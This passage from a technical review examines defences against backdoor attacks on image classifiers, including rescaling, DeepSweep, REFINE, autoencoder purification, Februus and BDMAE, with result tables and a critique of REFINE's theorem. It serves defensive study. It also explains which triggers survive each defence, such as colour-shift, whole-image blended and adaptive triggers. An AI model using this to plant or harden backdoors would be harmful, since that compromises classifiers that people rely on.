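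Rescaling (stage 1) failed most clearly against SIG, leaving an ASR of 95.3%. Miah and Bi say stage 2 is needed because SIG has high-frequency components spread over the image. But shrinking would have destroyed a pattern as fine as single pixels, so stripes several pixels wide fit the result better. The full defence also did worse against SIG than stage 2 alone, with an ASR of 22.6% instead of 3.2%. Perhaps the super-resolution network sharpened the stripes and so spread them over several bands, where no single mask could remove them. Poison Ink was the next hardest attack for rescaling, which left an ASR of 16.5%. Its trigger follows the outlines in the image, which a super-resolution network is built to keep crisp because they are part of the content.

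Results on other classifiers varied more. On MobileNetV1, a small network for phones, Lite-BD reduced the ASR of SIG to 0.4%, but PA was only 26.2%. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of tiles, the BadNets patch still had an ASR of 17.5% after Lite-BD.

Each stage played a similar role on GTSRB and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. On GTSRB, the Real-ESRGAN version had the lowest average ASR of the defences that Miah and Bi compared, though it was weaker against BadNets. Two diffusion-based defences had higher CA and PA in some tests. Lite-BD's main advantage over those two is speed, as it was at least 28 times as fast on CIFAR-10.

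### When a changed label is a false alarm

Lite-BD can use only the classifier's labels to check whether an operation has worked. Miah and Bi interpret a changed label as a sign that the operation removed a trigger, since the label should change once the trigger fails, while a clean image should keep its label.

For triggered images, the first half of this reasoning often holds up well. Rescaling left only 4% of BadNets images with the attacker's label, and almost all the others received their true label. But a changed label is not always correct. Against SIG, roughly 29% of the images received a label that was neither the attacker's nor the true one.

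Clean images are the greater difficulty. In a 32 × 32 pixel image of a traffic sign, the strokes of a "3" and an "8" may be only a pixel or two wide. Shrinking merges them, and the super-resolution network may then draw the wrong digit. If the classifier labels the original as a 30 limit and the rescaled copy as 80, the rule treats the sign as a triggered image that the defence has repaired, and replaces the correct label with the wrong one. This is most likely when classes differ only in details too fine to survive shrinking, or when the classifier was already close to choosing another label.

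How often a changed label indicates a trigger depends on how common triggers are. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images carry a trigger and that rescaling changes the labels of 5% of the clean ones, producing 4,995 false alarms. Even if all 100 triggered images also change their label, only about 2% of the changes come from a trigger. The band search increases the risk of false alarms because each query gives a clean image another chance to change its label. If one change were enough to overturn the original answer, ten bands that each affected 2% of clean images could overturn up to 20% of their labels. Cutting a low band is especially risky because it removes the broad shapes and colours.

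The detector STRIP uses the opposite inference, treating an image as probably clean if overlaying another picture changes its label. Both inferences can be right, because an overlay mostly disturbs the content, while rescaling is assumed to disturb mostly the trigger. Lite-BD's rule is reliable only to the extent that this assumption about rescaling holds.

*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) found that triggers often survive blurring. The experiment used average and median filters to blur clean and triggered images, then counted how many labels changed in each group. The paper concluded that blurring could not reliably expose visible triggers, probably because it left part of the pattern intact and the classifier had learned the pattern robustly.

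A defender who has some trusted clean images can measure the rule's false-alarm rate beforehand by counting how many of their predicted labels change after rescaling. The defender can also require more evidence than a changed label. In TRIM, a defence by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, a filter first picks out a suspicious region, and a changed prediction serves only to confirm the suspicion. TRIM then repaints only that region.

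## Adapting the classifier to transformed images

The shifts and filters described so far leave the classifier unchanged. This limits how strongly a defender can transform an image, because a classifier trained on ordinary photographs makes more mistakes on distorted ones. If the defender also trains the classifier on distorted images, the classifier may tolerate transformations strong enough to disable the trigger.

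Qiu and colleagues tested this idea with DeepSweep in 2021. In one test, they applied six transformations in a row to photographs of celebrities. CA fell from 96% to 40%, and ASR was still 36%. They then fine-tuned the classifier by briefly training it further on clean images distorted in the same six ways. CA rose to 84% and ASR fell to 1%. Against a trigger of faint noise on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised CA on transformed images from 61% to 79% and lowered ASR from 42% to 20.5%. Fine-tuning also lowers ASR because it changes the weights that hold the backdoor.

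### How DeepSweep chooses its transformations

The 71 transformations in DeepSweep's library are all forms of data augmentation. Of these, 22 move or drop pixels, 16 compress or simplify the image, and 27 add noise or change its colours. The other six come from defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead an ordinary classifier. Each transformation follows a fixed formula, sometimes with random settings, rather than using a neural network trained to redraw images.

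The attack database contains eight backdoored classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10, GTSRB or PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 celebrities. The search uses three of them, whose triggers are a watermark across the picture, a small pattern in the corner and faint noise. The other five test whether the chosen defence works on attacks outside the search. The search starts from the ranking of single transformations described earlier and then takes three steps:

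1. Keep the best six. These form the fine-tuning policy.
2. Apply all six to 10,000 clean images, and train each backdoored classifier on the results for five epochs, or passes through the data.
3. Try every combination of the six on triggered images, using the fine-tuned classifiers. The combination with the lowest average ASR becomes the inference policy, provided that it beats the full set by at least one percentage point.

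Six functions give only 63 combinations, so the last step is quick. The search selected these transformations:

| Transformation | Effect | In the inference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Optical distortion | Bends straight lines towards the centre | No |
| Median filter after brightening | Smooths a brightened copy of the image | Yes |
| Median filter with darkening | Smooths a copy shrunk to 75% | No |
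| Median filter after shrinking | Smooths a copy shrunk to 80% | Yes |
| Random shrinking and padding | Works much like ShrinkPad | No |
| Random affine transformation | Shifts the image by up to 16%, rotates it by up to 4 degrees and rescales it by up to 16% | Yes |

Stage 1 of the defense fine-tunes the classifier on clean images distorted by all six transformations. In stage 2, every image passes through the two median filters and the random affine transformation before classification. The filters damage the trigger's detail, and the affine transformation moves what remains. Using all six transformations in stage 2 was slightly worse, with a CA of 84% instead of 91% on the celebrity photographs.

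### What DeepSweep achieved

This table compares DeepSweep with ShrinkPad-4. Each cell gives CA, then ASR, in per cent. The first three attacks are the ones used in the search.

| Trigger and dataset | No defence | ShrinkPad-4 | DeepSweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise, CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 98.5 | 85.5 / 73.5 | 81.0 / 18.0 |
| Corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | 89.5 / 99.0 | 85.0 / 98.5 | 82.5 / 8.0 |
| Watermark, PubFig | 96.0 / 100 | 96.0 / 99.5 | 91.0 / 1.0 |
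| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 83.0 / 100 | 72.0 / 100 | 78.5 / 4.5 |
| Coloured square, CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 100 | 80.0 / 7.5 | 78.0 / 4.0 |
| Coloured square, PubFig | 95.5 / 100 | 94.0 / 1.5 | 87.0 / 1.5 |
| White square, GTSRB | 96.0 / 98.5 | 94.5 / 8.0 | 90.5 / 3.5 |
| White square, CIFAR-10, a different target for each class | 87.5 / 67.0 | 62.5 / 13.0 | 76.5 / 2.0 |
| Average | 90.7 / 95.4 | 83.7 / 50.2 | 83.1 / 5.3 |

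The two defences had almost the same average CA, but DeepSweep's average ASR was about a tenth of ShrinkPad's. Both worked against the square triggers. DeepSweep did better on the watermarks, the noise and the corner pattern, which ShrinkPad-4 barely affected or only partly suppressed.

Each figure comes from only 200 images, so a measured ASR of 4% is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 8%. The five validation attacks are also similar to those used in the search, since their triggers are all squares or watermarks. Qiu and colleagues claim only that the defence works against other triggers of the same kinds. They exclude triggers that are a natural part of the scene, such as a special pair of glasses.

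The amount of clean data is a more serious limitation. DeepSweep uses 10,000 images, nearly as many as the 11,070 PubFig images that the original classifier was trained on. A defender with that many trustworthy, labelled photographs could consider training a new classifier instead.

DeepSweep performed much worse in a later test. *Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied it to nine attacks on CIFAR-10. ASR was still 54.6% for BadNets, 53.2% for a blended trigger and 45.7% for WaNet. For faint noise it was 15.7%, close to the original 18%. Tianwei Zhang worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference.

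Jiang and colleagues also designed a trigger that shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount, and its ASR after DeepSweep was 87.6%. Such a trigger has no position or fine detail, so moving the pixels or smoothing them with a median filter leaves it almost intact.

### Whether fine-tuning is enough

If fine-tuning removes the backdoor, there is no need to transform incoming images. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that ordinary fine-tuning removes backdoors when a user adapts a pretrained network to a new task, and that a variant called super-fine-tuning also works on a finished classifier with limited data.

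Fine-tuning was less dependable in other experiments. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned on transformed images but did not transform the incoming ones, ASR on PubFig fell to zero for the watermark trigger but reached 100% for the square trigger. Fine-tuning can also revive a backdoor. On GTSRB, removing suspicious neurons had reduced ASR to 2%, and fine-tuning the pruned network raised it to 54.5%. These results support transforming the inputs as well, at least for a defender who doesn't know which trigger to expect.

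### The argument against fixed labels

REFINE (Chen et al., 2025) keeps the classifier's weights unchanged and changes what its labels mean. It adapts model reprogramming, a technique that gives a trained network a new task by altering only its inputs and how its outputs are interpreted.

Chen and colleagues argue that an ordinary transformation must destroy the trigger while preserving the features that the classifier associates with, say, frogs, because the label "frog" keeps its original meaning. The transformation does not distinguish the trigger's features from the frog's, so it alters them all. If it is mild, the trigger survives along with the frog, and making it stronger damages both. They conclude that as long as the labels are fixed, the defender has to trade accuracy for protection.

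In their tests on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets trigger, CA fell as ShrinkPad's padding grew, which is one sign of this trade-off. They found the same with the masked-autoencoder defence of Sun and colleagues. They also recorded the features that the classifier computed for each image. As the strength rose, the features of triggered images changed more, but the centre of the clean images' features moved too. The evidence for this shift is a set of t-SNE plots, which compress many dimensions into two. Such plots tend to keep close neighbours together but distort larger distances, so they illustrate the shift without measuring it.

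A defender who could reconstruct the trigger would know what to remove and could avoid the trade-off. But Chen and colleagues found reconstruction unreliable. BTI-DBF, a recent method, recovered the BadNets square well and reduced its ASR to 5.6%. When the trigger was a blended Hello Kitty picture, the method produced a pattern quite unlike it, and ASR was still 61.5%.

### What REFINE's theorem establishes

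Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on this inequality:

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

Here x is an image, x̃ is its transformed version, and F returns the classifier's probabilities for K classes. The left side is the average change in these probabilities. On the right, μ and μ̃ are the distributions of the classifier's features before and after the transformation. W₁, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the smallest average distance the features must move to turn μ into μ̃. The factor α is the largest ratio of the probability density of x̃ given x to the overall density of x̃.

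According to Chen and colleagues, a defence has to change the prediction for a triggered image, which requires a large feature distance. Existing defences keep the distance small to preserve accuracy, which limits their protection.

The inequality is false as stated. Suppose the only possible images are a frog and a truck, equally common, and the transformation turns each into the other. The features have the same distribution before and after, so W₁ is zero, and so is the right side. But every prediction changes, so the left side is well above zero. The inequality still fails if we replace each image with a continuous distribution of slightly noisy copies, which gives the images proper probability densities, with α equal to 2.

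The error is in a step of the proof that splits one average over pairs of images into two averages. The step involves two classes for each pair, the one whose probability falls most and the one whose probability rises most. These classes depend on the pair, but the proof treats them as the same for all pairs.

Even a correct inequality of this form would not support the conclusion. It would set a maximum for the change in predictions, so a larger feature distance would allow a larger change without guaranteeing one. It also applies to clean and triggered images separately. An ideal purifier would leave the features of clean images unchanged and move those of triggered images a long way, and the theorem allows this with fixed labels. The label mapping does not appear in the theorem, so the case for changing the labels depends on the experiments.

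### How REFINE works

The defender needs a set of clean images similar to the classifier's training data, but not their labels. REFINE then works as follows:

1. Let the original classifier label every clean image. These predictions, called pseudo-labels, serve as the correct answers during training.
2. Draw a random one-to-one mapping M between the classifier's labels and the final labels, in which no class keeps its own name. In one published example, the classifier's output "airplane" means "cat".
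3. Train a network T to transform the images so that the remapped output matches the pseudo-label. The classifier F does not change.
4. Return M(F(T(x))) for each incoming image x.

In the example, T must turn a photograph of a cat into an image that the classifier labels "airplane". T is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and then builds a new one of the same size. It can alter the whole picture, whereas older reprogramming methods add a learned pattern around the image. Against BadNets, one of these older methods had a CA of 75.5%, compared with 90.5% for REFINE.

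T learns by minimising two losses, L = L_ce + λ·L_sup, where λ sets the weight of the second. The first, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the remapped classifier gives to the pseudo-label. It penalises wrong or hesitant answers. The second, the supervised contrastive loss, compares the transformed images with each other. For image i, it is:

−(1/|P(i)|) · Σₚ log[exp(x̃ᵢ·x̃ₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(x̃ᵢ·x̃ₐ/τ)]

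The index p runs over P(i), the other images in the batch with the same pseudo-label as image i, while a runs over every image in the batch except i. The dot product x̃ᵢ·x̃ₚ measures how similar two transformed images are, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes degrees of similarity. Minimising the loss moves transformed images of frogs closer together and farther from transformed images of trucks.

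Chen and colleagues found nothing that a person could recognise in the transformed images this training produces. REFINE is therefore not purification in the usual sense, and neither a human inspector nor a different classifier could use its images.

### REFINE's results and the role of remapping

Chen and colleagues tested REFINE against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on 50 classes of ImageNet. ASR was below 3% in all 14 tests. One attack, BATT, uses rotation to a particular angle as its trigger. ShrinkPad and the masked autoencoder left its ASR at 100% on both datasets, while REFINE reduced it to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 2.7% on ImageNet. REFINE lowered CA by less than three points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, CA rose slightly in three tests and fell in four, by at most 4.5 points.

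The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results without the remapping or without the contrastive loss. Each cell gives CA, then ASR, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | No remapping | No contrastive loss | Full REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.7 / 100 | 91.2 / 70.8 | 89.3 / 1.4 | 90.9 / 0.7 |
| Blended | 91.1 / 98.8 | 90.6 / 75.3 | 90.4 / 0.1 | 90.7 / 0.5 |
| WaNet | 91.1 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.5 | 89.1 / 1.5 | 90.5 / 0.9 |
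| PhysicalBA (patch trained to survive transformations) | 93.6 / 100 | 92.9 / 1.6 | 88.6 / 2.0 | 90.9 / 1.4 |
| BATT | 92.4 / 99.9 | 91.7 / 72.5 | 88.8 / 5.9 | 90.9 / 2.0 |
| Label-consistent | 92.3 / 99.7 | 91.9 / 69.2 | 90.4 / 0.6 | 90.6 / 1.3 |
| Adaptive-Patch (patch designed to evade detection) | 90.5 / 100 | 89.8 / 62.9 | 88.1 / 0.3 | 90.2 / 0.3 |

The contrastive loss raised CA by up to 2.3 points. Remapping had a far larger effect on ASR, and the training procedure suggests a simpler explanation for this than the theorem. The pseudo-label is the classifier's output for the original image, so without remapping, T can match every pseudo-label by copying its input, which preserves the trigger. With remapping, a copy produces the wrong label for every training image, so T has to redraw the image. Fixed labels do not always force the trade-off, however, since T disabled PhysicalBA's trigger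 even with the original labels and kept CA at 92.9%.

However, remapping also makes a low ASR easier to achieve. Suppose the attacker's label is "airplane" and the trigger survives T. Given a picture of a truck, the classifier returns "airplane" and M changes this to "cat". The attack counts as a failure, even though it has succeeded for an attacker who only wants the truck misclassified. PA would reveal such cases, but Chen and colleagues report only CA and ASR.

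They do provide some evidence that T removes the BadNets trigger. After the transformation, triggered and clean images look much alike, and their features overlap in the class they plotted. Measuring PA for all seven attacks would show whether T also removes the other triggers.

### An attacker who knows about REFINE

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how REFINE works. This attacker builds a transformation network and a random label mapping like the defender's, then fine-tunes the backdoored classifier to keep both its normal training loss and the REFINE loss low, so that the defender's own training has little to correct. REFINE still reduced ASR from 100% to about 1% on both datasets, and CA changed by about two points or less. The attack had already lowered CA on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 84.5%, which a user might notice.

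The defender's random mapping is a real obstacle for this attacker, since ten classes allow more than 1.3 million mappings in which no class keeps its original label. But the attack is also weak, because its added loss rewards accurate classification after the transformation and does not directly reward a trigger that survives it. A stronger attacker could train the trigger against many different transformation networks and mappings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more advanced attack might succeed, because REFINE has no theoretical guarantee.

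### What a black-box user lacks

Both defences need clean data, and a user who rents a classifier online may have none. REFINE can use unlabelled data, but CA falls when there is less of it. Against BadNets, CA was 91.2% with the whole CIFAR-10 training set, 83.9% with a fifth of it and 78.0% with a tenth, or 5,000 images. The images need not come from exactly the same source, since training T on CINIC-10, a different collection with the same classes, gave a CA of 88.4%.

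DeepSweep also needs the classifier's weights, because it changes them. REFINE leaves them unchanged, but its standard version needs them to calculate how each adjustment to T would affect the output. For black-box use, Chen and colleagues train a substitute classifier to imitate the original's confidence scores on clean images. They then train T on the substitute and use T with the original. ASR was below 4% for all seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and CA was between 87% and 90%.

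In six of these seven tests, the substitute was a good defence by itself. It had never seen a trigger, so its ASR was at most 4.3%, and its CA was two to four points higher than that of the original classifier with REFINE. Against WaNet, however, the substitute's ASR was 99.8%, so a user who does not know the attack could not safely rely on the substitute alone. A user who sees only labels, or has no clean images, could not build it by this method.

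## Finding the trigger region and restoring it with an autoencoder

A patch trigger changes only a few pixels, but the defences described so far alter the whole image to disable it, which can damage content outside the patch. If a defender could find the patch and replace only those pixels, the rest of the image would stay unchanged and the classifier would need no retraining. To do this, the defender must locate a trigger of unknown appearance and guess what it covers. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, can help with both, although an early defence that used one still rebuilt the entire image.

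### Rebuilding whole images from familiar features

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. Its middle layer, the bottleneck, holds far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so the network cannot simply copy the image. It has to learn which features the training images have in common and describe each image in terms of them. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

E = (1/2n) · Σᵢ ‖A(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

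Here A(xᵢ) is the network's reconstruction of the training image xᵢ, and n is the number of training images.

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, considered a company that buys a trained digit classifier from a dishonest vendor. They put an autoencoder in front of the classifier and trained it on 60,000 clean handwritten digits, without using their labels. The autoencoder reproduces handwritten digits almost unchanged but distorts unfamiliar patterns such as the trigger, because it can build its output only from the features it has learned. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as reconstructing the input according to the training distribution. The classifier may no longer respond to the distorted trigger.

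The trigger in this experiment was any image of the digit 4 printed in a computer font, rather than a patch. A printed 4 resembles a handwritten one but differs from it consistently. Liu and colleagues trained ten backdoored classifiers, one for each possible target label. On average, the classifiers gave printed 4s the attacker's label 99.2% of the time without the autoencoder and 9.8% of the time with it.

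After reconstruction, about one printed 4 in ten still received the target label, which is about the same rate as for a classifier with no backdoor. A clean classifier gives each printed 4 one of the ten labels, and each label is the target in one of the ten tests, so its average match is exactly 10%. The backdoored classifiers also agreed with a clean one on 96.8% of the reconstructed 4s. The autoencoder therefore disabled this backdoor almost completely, but it did not always preserve the content. Some reconstructions were too distorted for a person to tell which digit they showed.

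Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97.8% to 95.4% for the backdoored classifiers and from 98.0% to 97.0% for the clean one. Photographs vary much more than digits, so a bottleneck narrow enough to lose the trigger is likely to lose useful detail too. For every attack in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, an autoencoder of this kind lowered CA more than ShrinkPad did.

### Cutting out the most influential region

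*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) replaces only part of the image. It uses GradCAM, which traces a prediction back through the classifier to show which regions contributed most to it. Februus covers the most influential region with a plain box, then fills it in using a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that tries to spot its fakes. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to at most 0.25% on four datasets. Leaving the box unfilled lowered accuracy by as much as 10 points. Februus is a white-box defence because GradCAM needs access to the classifier's internal values.

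In a clean image, the most influential region is often the subject. When Sun and colleagues tested Februus on faces, with a newer version of GradCAM and a different classifier, PA was 89.5% but CA was 65.5%. Doan and colleagues had measured a CA of 91.8% on faces, so the damage to CA depends heavily on the set-up.

### Masked autoencoders

Sun and colleagues' own defence, BDMAE (Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder), needs only the labels the classifier outputs. It uses a type of network that *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced for learning from unlabelled photographs.

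A masked autoencoder divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 14 × 14 squares, called tokens, each 16 pixels wide. During training, a random mask hides 75% of them, or 147 of the 196. The network's encoder processes the 49 visible tokens. Its decoder receives the result, along with a placeholder for each hidden token, and predicts the missing pixels. The training error covers only the hidden tokens.

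He and colleagues hid three quarters of each image because neighbouring parts of a photograph are usually alike, so a network could fill a few small gaps by extending the surrounding colours. With so much missing, it has to learn what whole objects and scenes look like. Its guesses may differ from the original but are usually plausible.

A masked autoencoder gets no information about a trigger that the mask hides completely, whereas an ordinary autoencoder receives the trigger as part of its input and may reproduce some of it. Because a masked autoencoder can work from a quarter of the image, a defender can also hide large random areas without knowing where the trigger is, and often still get a recognisable picture.

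BDMAE uses a public masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet, so the defender needs no images of their own. It enlarges small images to 224 × 224 pixels before restoring them and shrinks the result afterwards. Each token then covers about 2.3 × 2.3 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, and a 3 × 3 patch in the corner touches four tokens. For a mask m that is 1 where the image is hidden and 0 elsewhere, the restored image is:

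x̃ = (1 − m)·x + m·x̄

Here x̄ is the autoencoder's output. The formula has the same form as the one for stamping a patch trigger, with restored content in place of the trigger. The visible pixels keep their original values.

### Scoring each token

BDMAE first gives every token two scores for how likely it is to contain part of a trigger. It computes both scores from the same 25 restorations, made in five rounds of five random masks.

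The image-based score measures how much the image differs from its restoration. In each round, BDMAE combines the five restorations into one picture:

x̃ₒ = Σᵢ(mᵢ·x̃ᵢ) / Σᵢ mᵢ

At each position, this averages only the restorations in which that position was hidden. The masks in a round hide every token at least once, so no original pixels remain in the combined picture. BDMAE then compares this picture with the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two small windows at the same position, one in each image, the index is:

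SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

The means μ₁ and μ₂ measure brightness, and the variances σ₁² and σ₂² measure contrast. The covariance σ₁₂ shows whether the windows are light and dark in the same places, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Identical windows have an SSIM of 1, and unrelated ones are close to 0. The score for each token is the average over the five rounds:

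S_image = (1/5) · Σₒ [1 − SSIM(x, x̃ₒ)]

A trigger is largely unrelated to the content around it, so the autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce it, and the score in that region should be high.

The label-based score uses the classifier instead. If ŷ is the label of the original image and ŷᵢ is the label of restoration i, then:

S_label = (1/25) · Σᵢ mᵢ·[ŷᵢ ≠ ŷ]

The bracket equals 1 if the label changed and 0 otherwise. A token's score is therefore the share of restorations in which the mask hid the token and the label changed.

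For example, suppose that a trigger fits inside one token, that 19 of the 25 masks hide it, and that the label changes in exactly those 19 cases. The trigger's token scores 19/25, or 0.76. A typical clean token is also hidden in about 14 of those 19 cases, so it scores about 0.56, which is only modestly lower.

### Single pixels and large patterns

The image-based score works poorly for very small triggers. SSIM compares windows with an effective width of about five pixels, so a single odd pixel has little effect on it and may be hard to distinguish from ordinary restoration errors. When the trigger was a single coloured pixel on CIFAR-10, using only the image-based score gave an ASR of 20.0% and a PA of 73.4%. Using only the label-based score gave 0.5% and 91.0%, because hiding that pixel is enough to change the label.

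For large triggers, the label-based score works less well than the image-based score because a random mask seldom hides the whole pattern. A mask that covers 75% of the tokens completely hides a one-token trigger 75% of the time, a four-token trigger about 31% of the time, and a 16-token trigger less than 1% of the time. A 9 × 9 patch in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image touches 16 tokens. If the visible part still activates the backdoor, the label stays the same and the score does not reflect the trigger. Sun and colleagues saw the label-based version get worse as they enlarged a chessboard trigger. The image-based score is less affected because it can combine restorations that each hide a different part of the pattern into a trigger-free image.

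### One step of refinement

BDMAE refines both scores by retesting the most suspicious tokens with masks that follow the likely shape of the trigger. Most triggers form connected patterns, so a suspicious token is more likely to be part of the trigger if it is next to another suspicious token.

The procedure considers only the L highest-scoring tokens. For the image-based score, L is the number of tokens that score at least 0.2, and for the label-based score it is the sum of all the scores. BDMAE then repeats these steps ten times:

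1. Select the token with the highest score.
2. Add the token with the highest value of (S + 0.5·a)·σ, where a is 1 if the token borders one already selected and 0 if it does not, and σ is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each token. Continue until the selection contains L/2 tokens.
3. Hide the selected tokens, restore the image and submit it to the classifier.
4. If the label has changed, add β₀ = 0.05 to the score of each selected token and subtract 0.05 from each of the other L/2. If it has not changed, do the reverse.

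The last step can be written as S ← S ± β₀·(m − m̄), where m marks the selected half and m̄ the other half. The sign is positive if the label changed.

Suppose that L is 4 and that the trigger covers two neighbouring tokens, A and B, while C and D are clean and lie elsewhere. Their scores are 0.50, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.40. BDMAE selects A first. If the random numbers for B, C and D are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, their values in step 2 are:

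- B: (0.42 + 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.55
- C: 0.46 × 0.9 = 0.41
- D: 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20

B is chosen because it borders A, even though C has a higher score. The mask now covers the entire trigger, so the label should change from the attacker's "airplane" to, say, "frog". The table shows what happens when the label changes and what would happen if it stayed the same.

| Token | Content | Score before | Label changes | Label stays the same |
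|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trigger | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B | Trigger | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| C | Clean | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| D | Clean | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Before this step, clean token C scored higher than trigger token B. Afterwards, both trigger tokens scored higher than both clean ones, while the average was still 0.445. Ten steps can change a token's score by up to 0.5 in either direction, so a single misleading label matters less than in a defence that treats one changed label as proof of a trigger.

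Refinement targets the parts of the image that affect the classifier, and these may be only part of the visible pattern. In one example, the trigger on a photograph of a dog included a red line and a blue one. BDMAE removed the red line but left the blue one, and the classifier recognised the dog.

### Combining several restorations

After refinement, BDMAE averages the two scores for each token and replaces the tokens whose average reaches a threshold. Sun and colleagues found that the best threshold varied with the attack and the image size, so BDMAE uses five: 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. It hides the selected tokens and restores the image once for each threshold, then averages the five restored images with the same formula as before.

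If a token scores 0.62, all five masks hide it, so the average of five restorations replaces it. Only the masks with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.4 hide a token that scores 0.47. Any token that scores below 0.4 keeps its original pixels. The classifier's label for this combined image is the final answer.

BDMAE also limits how much of the image it repairs. If the lowest of its five thresholds would hide more than 25% of the tokens, it raises all five until that threshold hides no more than 25%. This matters on larger photographs, where the restored detail differs more from the original and the image-based scores are higher. In one test on ten ImageNet classes, this adjustment raised CA from 73.3% to 81.5%.

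### BDMAE's results on patch triggers

Sun and colleagues used the same settings in all their experiments. For each attack, they averaged 14 runs on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with different target labels or starting weights, and six runs on VGGFace2 and ImageNet. The patch triggers were squares one to three pixels across and, on the larger images, icons of 15 × 15 pixels.

With the smaller of two masked autoencoders, BDMAE gave a CA of 92.5% and a PA of 90.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with a CA of 93.3% without a defence. On GTSRB, the same autoencoder gave a CA of 98.2% and a PA of 95.3%. The table below shows results for the larger autoencoder on bigger images, averaged over all patch triggers. Each cell gives CA, PA and ASR, in per cent.

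| Defence | VGGFace2, 170 people | ImageNet, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 / 0.0 / 100 | 89.5 / 9.7 / 89.2 |
| Februus | 65.5 / 89.5 / 5.8 | Not tested |
| PatchCleanser | 93.0 / 43.0 / 56.9 | 84.5 / 58.0 / 37.1 |
| PatchCleanser, modified | 50.7 / 94.7 / 0.0 | 62.0 / 80.8 / 4.1 |
| Strong blur | 95.2 / 10.4 / 89.4 | 84.8 / 34.2 / 60.9 |
| Strong ShrinkPad | 88.3 / 54.4 / 38.3 | 86.7 / 56.7 / 36.0 |
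| BDMAE | 92.9 / 91.8 / 2.2 | 83.9 / 83.7 / 3.9 |

PatchCleanser, a defence against adversarial patches, covers parts of the image with two rounds of masks and checks whether the predicted labels agree. Sun and colleagues found that it often returned the attacker's label, so they also tested a modified version that relies more on majority voting. This version removed nearly all the triggers but made many more mistakes on clean images. BDMAE was the only defence in the table with high accuracy on both clean and triggered images. In a smaller comparison, it also outperformed DiffPure, which redraws the whole image with a diffusion model.

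BDMAE was less accurate when there were more classes. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reduced CA from 82.3% to 69.5%, and the loss was similar for classifiers without a backdoor. PA was higher than CA, at 73.9%. One likely reason is that the repair is applied to the trigger when an image has one, whereas in a clean image the highest scores fall on parts of the content.

The image-based score may even have hurt performance on these larger photographs. With one of the icons as the trigger, the label-based score alone gave a CA of 73.2% and a PA of 76.3%, compared with 69.4% and 71.4% for the two scores together. The main reason to combine them is therefore to handle larger or more complex triggers.

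### Triggers in several pieces

The label-consistent attack places its trigger in the four corners of the image, so no small rectangle can cover it. BDMAE still raised PA on GTSRB from 5.3% to more than 93%. Its advantage over simple filters is less clear for this attack, since a weak blur alone gave a PA of 92.3% and an ASR of 0.7% on CIFAR-10.

The input-aware attack was harder to stop. It draws a different trigger on every image, made of coloured curves or irregular shapes, often in several fragments. On CIFAR-10, BDMAE with the smaller autoencoder raised PA from 1.6% to 81.8% and reduced ASR from 98.4% to 10.5%. Strong ShrinkPad did about as well, with a PA of 80.6% and an ASR of 7.1%. On GTSRB, BDMAE left an ASR of 21.4% with the smaller autoencoder and 27.4% with the larger one.

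Preferring neighbouring tokens helped against these irregular triggers, and accuracy fell when Sun and colleagues removed this preference. The trigger does not have to be fully connected, because the random factor σ sometimes moves the selection to a separate fragment.

### When there is no region to find

A larger trigger hides more of the image, so more of the restored image is guesswork, even if the defender locates the trigger perfectly. Doan and colleagues enlarged a sticky-note trigger on GTSRB until it covered a quarter of the image. Februus still reduced ASR to 1.9%, but the classifier's accuracy on the restored signs was only 80.6%, compared with more than 96% for the original, smaller trigger.

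A trigger that covers the whole image leaves no clean region. BDMAE replaces at most 49 of the 196 tokens, so at least 147 still contain their part of the trigger. Raising the limit would not solve the problem, because the autoencoder fills the gaps using visible tokens that also carry the pattern, and it may continue that pattern into the gaps. The scores are also unreliable. Every random mask leaves a quarter of the trigger visible, so the label may never change, and the restored image may contain enough of the trigger to resemble the original.

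Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, tested BDMAE on CIFAR-10 using its official code and attack settings from Li and colleagues' BackdoorBox toolbox. BDMAE reduced the ASR of BadNets from 99.98% to 1.12%. For a trigger blended across the whole image, ASR was 99.96% without the defence and 99.88% with it. CA fell only from 80.3% to 78.6%, so a defender who checked only clean images would not notice the failure. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a local region that BDMAE could mask.

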